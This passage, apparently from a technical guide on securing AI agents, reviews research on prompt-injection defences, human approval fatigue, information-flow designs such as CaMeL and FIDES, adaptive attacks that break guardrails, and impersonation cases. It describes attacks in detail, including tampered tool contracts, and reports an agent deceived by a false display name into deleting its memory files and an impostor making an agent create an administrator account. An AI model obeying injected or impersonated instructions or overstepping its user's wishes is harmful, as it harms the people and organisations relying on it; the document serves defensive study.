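Aljumaily and colleagues also tested guardrails, which are defences that work through a model. The simplest was a warning in the prompt. They then added spotlighting, which marks text from outside so that the model can recognise it. Finally, they tested spotlighting together with a detector, which was the same model prompted to judge whether text was an attack. They used the success rates in each task to calculate how likely an attacker would be to succeed in one attempt or in ten, using the most effective of the prepared wordings for each defence.

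| Defence | 1.5B: one attempt | 1.5B: ten attempts | 7B: one attempt | 7B: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 67% | 91% | 77% | 85% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 52% | 84% | 44% | 60% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 21% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Hardened argument checks | 12% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Task-bound permissions | 4% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The uncertainty is large because there are only 13 tasks. For example, the 95% interval for the warning with the larger model runs from 62% to 100% after ten attempts. Still, a warning alone clearly fails against repeated attempts.

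The detector did much better than Aljumaily and colleagues expected. Their simulation assumed that every guardrail becomes less effective as the attacker keeps trying, until all attacks succeed. With the larger model, the detector stopped every attack, including those on the pressure report, which the rules couldn't stop. With the smaller model, 21% of attempts succeeded. If every task were equally vulnerable, the success rate after ten attempts would be about 90%, but the calculated figure was only 38% because the detector's failures, too, were concentrated in certain tasks.

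Combining the detector and spotlighting with task-bound permissions stopped all 156 attacks on each model. The larger model still completed every harmless episode, while the smaller one completed 44%. However, the test included no text written to evade the detector, and small changes in wording can have large effects. In a separate measurement with the smaller model, an instruction attributed to the document's owner succeeded in 50% of 24 samples, while one presented as an urgent system notice succeeded in 4%. Adding a warning to the prompt made no measurable difference.

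Models also differ widely in the share of attacks they obey. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Without additional safeguards, Anthropic's latest models carried out 0.09% of the attacks on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 19.03%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, and these attacks didn't adapt to the models under test either. But the results show that 64% and 84% aren't estimates for the large models a company would use today. Aljumaily and colleagues make a more lasting claim, that the gateway determines which attacks can pass and the model determines how often they do.

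### Human approval for what rules cannot judge

A person with access to the instruments or the invoice can often check facts that a rule can't, such as whether the pressure was normal or whether a dentist really treated the member. So the gateway can escalate calls that depend on such facts to a person.

To find which calls are worth escalating, Aljumaily and colleagues gave each tool a severity score. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, changing a configuration 9, and sending a message with confidential data 10. The harm of an episode is the highest score among the attacker's calls that the tools executed, and the study reports the average across episodes. The results below come only from simulation and assume the worst case, a model that obeys every injected instruction and tries every attack in the collection.

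With task-bound permissions and no reviewer, the average harm was 0.69 out of 10, which corresponds to the attacker getting a false file written in three of the 13 tasks (3 × 3/13 = 0.69). Asking a person to approve every call with a severity of 8 or more didn't change the result, because the rules had already blocked those attacks. Harm fell to 0.26 when the gateway instead escalated every call with a severity of 3 or more once the agent had read text from an untrusted source. This trigger requires taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows the mark, and it produced 0.57 approval requests per harmless task.

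The insurer would have trouble using this trigger. In the simulation, 40% of the harmless episodes involved untrusted text, but every claim the insurer receives begins with a letter from outside, so the gateway would escalate every payment and the handlers would have to check every claim again. A narrower trigger could exempt payments supported by an independent record, such as a notice that the clinic sent directly to the insurer.

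The severity scores also need adjusting because they depend on the tool and not the content. A false report gets 3 points even if someone relies on it to run a plant. Aljumaily and colleagues advise operators who consider false content more serious to set a lower threshold for review. For the insurer, a false case note could be worth more to an attacker than an email.

The gateway and its human reviewers depend on each other. Without gateway rules, the simulated reviewers let a severe action through in every episode because the model kept submitting requests. Even reviewers who never tired failed in 92.6% of episodes. The formula for independent failures does apply here. A reviewer who misses 10% of harmful requests has a 93% chance of approving at least one of 25.

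A fixed limit on escalations per episode helps against this. Once the limit is reached, the gateway denies all further requests without asking a reviewer. With reviewers without rules, a limit of one cut the share of episodes with severe actions from 100% to 17%, and a limit of two cut it to 37%. With task-bound permissions also in place, a limit of one reduced average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and the completion of harmless tasks by about half a percentage point. The limit has to apply separately to each letter. If all of the morning's post shared one limit, a hostile letter could use it up, and the gateway would then deny honest members' payments without review.

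Human reviewers also can't make up for missing rules. When the simulation kept each rule with a probability of 80%, harm under the task-bound policy rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and at 60% it rose to 3.21. Adding review after untrusted input lowered harm in the 80% case from 1.62 to 0.80. With no rules left, harm was 10 with or without a reviewer.

All of this depends on an invented reviewer. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that the probability of catching a harmful request is

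*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*.

*L* is the average number of approval requests per harmless task and represents fatigue. *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts plus the earlier requests in the same episode, and represents the effect of being asked repeatedly. At the 0.57 requests per task given above, the reviewer catches 75% of harmful requests when *k* is 0 and 36% when *k* is 10. Aljumaily and colleagues state that they measured none of these values on people.

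### How people respond to approval requests

Measurements from 2026 suggest that human reviewers are much less attentive than assumed. The most direct one comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code used to ask developers for permission before it ran commands. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it would measure. In each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

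If reviewers caught false reports at this rate, review would only reduce the simulated harm from 0.69 to about 0.60, even if the attacker had just one attempt. The comparison is rough because spotting dangerous commands and false reports are different skills. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects.

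Behaviour in normal use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work. They may often do so because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger. Even so, people evidently do engage with a request when it gives them something to judge and comes when their answer can affect the work.

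Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The data are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading the associations as causes. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and see more prompts, although the difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents.

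The claims handlers may be more like the participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), who worked outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

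Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. When a model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to participants, they approved 46%. A third group set their own standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions outside the task.

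These approvals weren't all mistakes. Some participants may have welcomed a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of those who decided on every action, 88% approved the call, while 35% approved reading private messages. Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, so comparisons between groups are weaker than comparisons within them. But the study doesn't support the idea that an "ask first" rule, which postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer, protects people by itself.

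One reason for poor approval decisions is the content of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. Approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, means approving everything in the script. Wu and colleagues found weak evidence that seeing the changes may help. Developers who look at line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve several risky types of action.

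None of these studies observed claims handlers. A handler who receives a few approval requests a day about her own work may do far better than a developer approving the sixtieth command of the afternoon. This is a reason for the insurer to keep requests few and to measure what handlers catch by occasionally including a test case.

### What the approver should see

Suppose the gateway escalates a payment of 480 euros on claim 7731, and the handler sees the message "The treatment is covered and the clinic has confirmed the invoice." If the agent wrote this message, it may be repeating a lie from the letter, and a handler who relies on the message to approve the payment has not independently checked it.

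Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the permission prompts. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The developers removed the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When they restored the explanations and tool results, the classifier got worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When they gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so a reviewer evidently needs the original request.

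Even this design let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic also limits repeated attempts, as in the simulation. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over.

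A handler needs more information than this classifier does, because she has to judge the content of the claim. She needs to see the original letter and invoice, clearly labelled as coming from outside, next to data from the insurer's own systems: the contract's limit for the treatment, earlier payments, and the amount and claim number in the actual tool call. If the contract covers 180 euros and the agent proposes to pay 480, a screen showing both figures side by side lets her see the problem without any explanation from the agent.

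The agent's explanation can still be of use if software checks it first. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, require the model to submit its reasons as a form with fixed fields, including the purpose, the expected effect, the level of risk and any untrusted text that it relied on. The gateway treats every entry as an unproven claim and compares it with facts held by the server, such as the intent certificate, the current policy and the arguments of the call. For a numerical limit, the check is

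value in the call ≤ value in the explanation ≤ value in the certificate.

If the model's explanation gives a maximum payment of 180 euros but the call is for 480, the gateway denies the call. It also denies a call if the explanation leaves out an untrusted document that the model used. A person reviews the call if the policy evidence is incomplete or the explanation expresses uncertainty. An explanation that matches all the facts doesn't grant permission, because the call still has to pass the ordinary rules. Expressing certainty has no effect on the gateway's decision.

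In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote, the gateway always reached the intended decision and admitted none of 96 serious contradictions. This confirms that the software follows its specification, but it is weak evidence of its value against real attacks. In a test based on an established benchmark, the existing controls had already kept all 12 attack proposals from executing immediately. Comparing claims with facts turned these 12 results into outright denials, which would at least save the reviewers some work. The comparison can't catch a false statement about something the server has no data on. For example, if the insurer has no record from the dentist, there is nothing to contradict a false claim that the treatment took place.

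An approval can also go out of date. If a handler opens a request at ten and approves it at noon, a colleague may have paid the claim in between, or the member may have changed the bank account on file. Zhu and Wang therefore require the gateway to reload the facts after the approval and decide again before it executes the call. They did not test this step, because their experiments end once the draft is created. The gateway must also verify that the approval came from the handler and not from another program using her session.

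## Limiting what injected text can make the agent propose

A gateway and a human reviewer check proposals the model has already made. Other defences act earlier, on the tools available to the model, the text that reaches it, or how it responds to that text.

### Hiding tools until the task needs them

AgentCore hides tools that the policy would always deny, and Zhu and Wang's gateway hides those that the user's request doesn't justify. Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), the method in Iyer and Babu's *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), goes further and recalculates the list of visible tools before every step.

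RACG needs a contract for each tool. This is a machine-readable description of the facts that must hold before the tool can run, the facts it establishes, its cost and its level of risk. For riskier tools, the contract also lists authorisation facts, such as "payment confirmed". The gate searches for the sequence of tools that leads from the facts established so far to the user's goal with the lowest score, where

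score = sum of the tools' costs + λ × sum of their risk penalties.

The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high, and the operator chooses λ. The gate then shows the model only the next step of this sequence. If that step is a risky tool whose authorisation facts are missing, the gate instead shows a tool that can establish them. If there is no such tool, it shows no risky tool and escalates to a person.

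If a handler asks the claims agent to summarise a letter, the model isn't given `pay_claim`, because no sensible route to a summary includes it. If she asks the agent to settle claim 7731, the model is given `pay_claim` only after a trusted step, rather than a sentence in the letter, has established the authorisation fact. That step could be a check against the insurer's own records.

Iyer and Babu tested this with a worst-case agent, a simple program that obeys any injected instruction naming a visible tool. No real model can follow injected instructions more often, so the program's failure rate is an upper limit for all models. They wrote 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it, and attacked each task with three wordings of the injected instruction.

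| Tools visible to the agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% |
| Those that could run at that moment | 75% |
| The next step towards the goal, without the authorisation check | 25% |
| RACG | 0% |

When Iyer and Babu replaced the program with seven commercially hosted models, the last two rows stayed the same for every model. This is because the 25% corresponds to the 20 tasks they had built with a shortcut through the dangerous tool, and the other figure is zero because a model can't call a tool that the software doesn't offer. When they let the injected text forge the authorisation fact, the success rate returned to 25%.

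At its default setting, RACG completed every legitimate task, and the hosted models processed about 17% more text than they did without the authorisation check. When λ was set too low, RACG blocked half of the tasks that needed a risky tool.

For the claims agent, this protection ends when `pay_claim` becomes visible. The letter is still in the model's input, so an instruction to pay 480 euros instead of 180 takes effect one step later. Iyer and Babu themselves list wrong arguments and misuse after authorisation among the harms that RACG doesn't prevent.

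The gate also relies entirely on the tools' contracts for information about them. Iyer and Babu (2026) argue in a follow-up, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, that RACG moves the necessary trust from the model to these contracts. Suppose an attacker who can edit the list of tools changes the contract of `pay_claim` so that it lists no requirements and gives a summary as the output. When a handler asks for a summary, the shortest route is now a single call to `pay_claim`, so the gate shows that tool to the model. This attack worked for all eight dangerous tools in their test. Relabelling an irrelevant tool as low-risk did not work, because the tool still wasn't on any route to the goal.

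Iyer and Babu's repair, ContractGuard, checks the contracts before the gate uses them. It rejects a contract without a trusted signature and restores any field that differs from a signed reference copy. After a tool has run, it discards any fact that the tool's contract doesn't declare. Iyer and Babu used a program to try all 256 combinations of changes for each of the eight tools. Attacks still succeeded for seven tools with the signature check alone, and for seven with the signature check and the reference copy. The eighth tool was legitimately available in its task. No attacks succeeded with all the checks in place. The search also showed that an attacker could defeat an earlier version of ContractGuard by keeping a valid signature and emptying the list of required authorisations.

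This exhaustive search is stronger evidence than a handful of chosen attacks, but it covers only the changes that Iyer and Babu modelled. An attacker who can replace the reference copy defeats ContractGuard completely. The check after execution can stop a false fact from making the next tool visible, but it can't reverse a payment. The insurer wrote its five tools itself and could sign their contracts once, so it is at less risk than a company whose agents load tools from outside suppliers through MCP.

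### Making the plan before reading the letter

RACG's weakness is that the model choosing the amount has already read the letter. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) avoids this by using two models, building on the dual-LLM pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the tool calls without ever reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which combines CaMeL with formal checks of the plan, describes how the parts work together. If a handler asks the agent to settle claim 7731 and inform the member, the steps are as follows.

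1. The planning model receives the handler's request and the list of tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the letter in a variable, so the planning model never sees the contents.
3. Where the program needs something from the letter, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
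4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy.

In a plain notation, the program could look like this:

```
letter = read_letter(claim 7731)
record = read_record(member on claim 7731)
amount = quarantined_model("What sum does the invoice show?", letter)
pay_claim(7731, amount)
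send_email(record.email, "We have paid your claim.")
```

Suppose the letter contains an instruction to open another member's file and email it to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return a value for `amount`, and the program has no line that opens another file. Dongol reaches the same conclusion in a formal model of the pattern, where an injection cannot add a call. The labels protect the arguments of the calls. If the program had taken an email address from the letter, the policy could refuse to send a member's record there.

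The amount is harder to protect. The letter may say that the clinic has corrected the total to 480 euros and that any software should report this figure. The quarantined model then returns 480, which is the type of value the program expects from the letter. A policy that accepts amounts from letters up to 500 euros lets the false payment through, but if the policy rejects all such amounts, the agent can't pay new claims by itself. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the pattern to agents that operate a computer's screen, points out that separating the models doesn't necessarily prevent data from being manipulated.

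Debenedetti and colleagues tested this design on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. In 2025 they reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. A loss of seven percentage points is small for the protection the design provides, but the figure depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks let the agent make a complete plan before it reads anything.

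In claims handling, the necessary steps often depend on what the letters say, since some of the morning's letters contain claims and others are complaints or changes of address. The planning model can write a branch for each kind of letter it expects, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* notes that this pattern of planning in advance has no solution for tasks in which the untrusted data itself specifies the necessary actions.

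Branches also complicate the labels. Suppose a plan sets the payment to 180 euros and raises it to 480 if the quarantined model reports that the treatment was surgery. Both numbers come from the planning model, so a label that follows only the data would mark the result as trusted, even though the choice between them depended on the letter. Dongol shows that such labels aren't enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the conditions they depend on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) still finds gaps, for example when a branch doesn't run and so CaMeL never applies the label, and concludes that CaMeL offers no sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write.

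Later designs address parts of this. *SPA* (2026), made for agents that keep information between requests, checks the whole plan before running it. It applies a condition's label to every step that depends on that condition, and the quarantined model's answers keep the low trust of the text they came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents. Without such an extension, an instruction that one agent finds in a database can reach another agent as an ordinary message. The paper also predicts that CaMeL will solve more tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. Even with a better planner, though, the invoice amount would still have to come from text that an attacker may have written.

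### Taint tracking and the problem of too many marks

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time. It relies on taint tracking. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label with the set of people who may read it. When software or a model combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and

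readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Suppose only Anna and the handlers may read Anna's file, and only Ben and the handlers may read Ben's. If the model has read both files, only the handlers may read the text it produces. If the system requires every recipient of an email to be a permitted reader, the agent can't send Ben's diagnosis to Anna. Unlike AGATE's comparison of texts, this also works when the agent rewords the diagnosis, because the labels depend on what the model has read.

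Another rule prohibits untrusted data from influencing consequential actions, such as payments. This rule would stop an ordinary agent from processing claims, because everything the model produces after the letter enters the conversation is untrusted, including every proposed payment. FIDES therefore hides the letter in a variable before the planning model sees it. A quarantined model can answer questions about the contents, and the software can restrict its answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no.

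The policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence a payment, because one bit is too small to contain a command. The insurer could safely use this to check whether a letter includes an invoice. But injected text can still make the answer false, and if the question is whether the treatment was surgery, a false "yes" could be worth 300 euros. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. They suggest a stricter policy that also requires trusted arguments, but for the insurer this again rules out any amount taken from a letter.

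Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks allowed 152 successful injections. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo had scored as successes but that the researchers, after inspection, did not consider successful. Some of the excluded attacks had changed a text without changing the agent's calls or disclosing confidential data. The exclusion is reasonable because FIDES doesn't claim to prevent such changes, but a false sentence in a case note is the same kind of change.

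The checks also blocked useful work. This table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES recovered much of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its average advantage over the ordinary agent with checks rose from about 8 to 16 percentage points. Better models won't eliminate some of the remaining failures, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Paying a claim based on a letter is the same kind of task.

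Over-marking, or label creep, occurs when a restrictive label on a piece of data spreads to everything that data contributes to. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that this can make agents unusable unless there are safe rules for relaxing labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which argues for controls outside the model, concedes that strict flow rules can block legitimate tasks, such as following outside documentation.

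The insurer can avoid some of this by starting a new conversation for each letter, so that one letter's labels don't spread to the next claim. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examines more generally how the number of agents and the division of tools among them affect the work lost.

*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and removes the labels from the others. In tests with an agent based on Qwen3-8B, a small model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. None of 34 attack calls got past a policy like that of FIDES, though zero out of 34 is compatible with a true rate of about 8%. Because the method estimates when a label is needed instead of always applying it, the policy's decisions are only as reliable as that estimate.

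### Adaptive attacks on guardrails and trained models

Unlike these designs, guardrails and training on examples of attacks are meant to make a model better at recognising malicious instructions. Developers usually measure the success of such guardrails and training with a fixed collection of attacks, as Aljumaily and colleagues did with their detector.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences and broke most of them in more than 90% of cases. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker adjusts the text to the defence. In the automated versions, a program writes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

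| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks text so that the model can tell its source | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | classify text as safe or injected | above 90% |
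| PIGuard | classifies text as safe or injected | 71% |
| MELON | runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against theirs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

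Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages. One claimed that company policy required employees to log each calendar change by deleting a particular file. Such texts, like the false approvals in Shayoni and colleagues' tests, are hard for a classifier to flag without also flagging genuine messages.

These rates describe an attacker with far more resources than a typical dishonest member. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and in the tests of classifiers the attacker also received the classifier's confidence score. A member who posts a letter learns only whether the money arrives. But if the insurer uses a model and a filter that anyone can buy, an attacker can practise on a private copy and post only the version that works. Two of the 12 defences address users who try to get harmful content from a model, rather than injection. All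 12 work through a model, so the study provides no evidence about designs such as CaMeL and FIDES. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Newer models resist fixed attacks better, but unevenly. *LivePI*, from May 2026, tested five models in OpenClaw, an agent with access to a user's files and accounts. The test ran on a real server with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that the researchers controlled. It included 169 attacks with goals such as transferring money or forwarding private emails. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, by where the agent encountered them.

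| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Code repositories (4) | Public web posts (50) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

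The rate was 100% in group chats because OpenClaw's software passed other participants' messages to the model in the same role as the user's, so the model had little basis for treating them as untrusted. Without the group chats, the overall rates range from about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A handler at the insurer could cause the same problem by pasting a member's letter into her request. CaMeL wouldn't help there either, because its planning model treats the request as trusted.

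Developers also publish their own tests. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes adaptive attacks and results on ART, a benchmark that grew out of a public competition with 1.8 million submissions. Most of ART's tests are private, so developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't repeat them either. The 0.09% in the evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and the 10.7% in *LivePI* aren't directly comparable, because the models, tasks and attacks were all different. Both evaluations used fixed attacks, so neither shows how well the models would resist attackers like those in Nasr and colleagues' study.

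*LivePI* also tested a defence with GPT-5.3-Codex that combined a filter for suspicious phrases with a gate for tool calls. The gate used general rules and seven rules written for this environment. Attack success fell from 27.2% to zero, and the defence interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in ordinary work. The zero may overstate the protection, because the rules target the benchmark's attacks and a call counts as stopped even when the gate sends it to a person, who might approve it. The seven rules did not cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks, so a company with more sensitive systems should expect more interruptions.

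### Guaranteed limits and resistance to persuasion

Costa and colleagues argue that banking, medicine and other critical uses need deterministic guarantees, because defences that depend on a model's judgement can always fail. The adaptive attacks strongly support their criticism of guardrails. The attack success rate rose from 1% with fixed wording to more than 95% once the attacker could adjust the wording. Injected text cannot add a call to a CaMeL plan that is already written, however it is worded.

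But these guarantees cover particular properties, such as which calls the agent can make and who can receive which data. None of these designs guarantees that 480 euros is the right amount. The guarantees also depend on assumptions about what can be trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) develops this approach further and, like the earlier designs, assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools' software are trustworthy.

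The opposing argument is that if the rules have to accept a value from the letter, they can't reduce the number of false values, so the outcome depends on whether the model accepts what the letter says. The test by Aljumaily and colleagues supports this: with their larger model, the detector stopped the false pressure reports that even perfect task-bound permissions had let through. Iyer and Babu also rely on the model's own resistance to prevent misuse of the visible tools. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against guardrails because the detector was tested only on prepared wordings. It shows that a model can reduce this harm, but not that it can do so against an attacker who keeps trying.

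It also doesn't follow that a more resistant model is the only remedy. Suppose the gateway ties each letter to one claim and allows one payment of at most 500 euros on it. If *n* hostile letters arrive and each persuades the model with probability *p*, the expected loss is at most

*n* × *p* × 500 euros.

If hostile letters succeeded as often as the email attacks in *LivePI*, a hundred of them would cost up to 1,000 euros at a 2% success rate and up to 10,000 euros at 20%. An attacker who has practised on the same model may push the success rate, *p*, close to 1, and the loss could then reach 50,000 euros. Better training lowers *p* for most attackers, but not reliably for the most determined ones. The gateway's limit holds against all attackers but still permits a considerable loss.

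The insurer can reduce the loss further by taking the amount from a source other than the letter. If the clinic reports the treatment and its price directly, the plan can use that price, and the policy can reject any amount labelled as coming from a member. The letter's wording then does not influence the payment. This works only if the insurer can verify that the report came from the clinic.

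## How a false caller obtains a permitted call

The gateway bases its decision on the principal, whose authority the call uses. The caller, the person or program that actually sent the request, may be someone else. If a stranger sends a request in a handler's name, the gateway correctly finds that a handler may pay 480 euros on claim 7731, and the payment goes through, even though the gateway should have checked what the stranger may do.

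### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

Authentication establishes who is making a request, authorisation determines whether that person or program may do what the request asks, and attribution determines who is answerable for the result. At the insurer, the sign-in service authenticates a handler when she enters her password, and issues her token. The gateway authorises each call. If a payment turns out to be wrong, the insurer uses the log to attribute it to someone.

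Authentication, authorisation and attribution can each fail while the others work. If five handlers share one account, the gateway can confirm that the account is genuine and may pay claims, but nobody can tell which handler made a payment. If a thief uses a handler's token, authentication has failed unnoticed, authorisation works as designed, and the log records the handler as the caller. *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss* (Alger, 2026) quotes Jeremy London, an engineering director at Keeper Security, on a related case, in which an agent can present valid credentials, follow its instructions exactly and still disclose data to a requester with no right to it, because nobody checked.

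The gateway handles only authorisation, so it inherits any mistake about identity that happens before a call reaches it. Such mistakes can arise in four places:

- A person deceives the agent in conversation.
- A person deceives the platform that tells the gateway who the user is.
- A stranger's request runs under the authority of whoever set up the workflow.
- Software executes data that looks like a model's tool call, although no model produced it.

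### A false name in a chat

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave several AI agents email accounts, chat access and control over their own virtual machines, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, and each had an owner who had configured it and could change its permissions. They talked to their owners and other people on Discord, where each account has a fixed user ID and a display name that its holder can change.

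One participant repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The participant then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused again.

Next, the participant opened a private channel with Ash under the false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from that channel, and it took the participant for its owner because of the name and tone. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and conversation records. It also accepted a new name and a new administrator, and began preparing to shut down.

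In the first channel, Ash recognized "Chris" as the person it had just refused only by comparing the account with that account's earlier messages. The new channel had no earlier messages to compare. Checking the account's user ID against the real owner's would have worked in both channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to the agent's instructions, but they call this a partial remedy because agents that work across many platforms may not find a stable ID on each of them. It would also leave the comparison to the model, which a caller could persuade to ignore a mismatch. Ordinary software can compare the two IDs without that risk.

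Ash's tools had no restrictions, so the case doesn't test a gateway. A gateway that received the Discord user ID with each message would have blocked the deletion of the files if it had a rule reserving such actions for the owner. If it had instead attributed every instruction to the owner, the deletion would have appeared to be the owner's request. The insurer would also have to choose how its gateway identifies the person giving an instruction if its handlers instructed the claims agent in a shared chat instead of signing in individually.

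The case shows that this kind of deception can work, but one episode with one agent can't show how often it does. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5. Other models may be harder to deceive, but they would still have had only a name and a tone of voice to judge by, unless their software gave them the owner's ID.

### An email address accepted as proof

In the next case, the attacker doesn't have to manipulate a model. ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that companies use for IT support and other internal processes. Employees can reach its chatbot from outside programs such as Slack, so the platform has to establish which program sent a message and which employee wrote it.

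AppOmni, a security company, found in October 2025 that both checks were weak in a group of connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The outside program proved its identity with a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped every customer the same unchanging secret. The platform then linked the message to an employee's account by email address alone. Anyone who had the secret could act as any employee whose email address they knew. These connections skipped the employer's single sign-on and its multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone.

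AppOmni considered the impersonation by itself a fairly small risk. An attacker could at most have sent support staff a convincing message in a colleague's name, and couldn't have read the reply. The flaw became critical because ServiceNow supplied customers with a ready-made AI agent that could create records in any database table, and the false user could give it tasks. In AppOmni's demonstration, someone without an account impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new account with full administrator rights.

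The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the platform attributed the whole conversation to the administrator, so the impostor could also send the confirmation. Human approval depends on authentication as much as the original request does. At the insurer, a thief with a handler's token could propose a payment of 3,000 euros and then approve it, unless the gateway sent the approval request to a different person or required new proof of identity.

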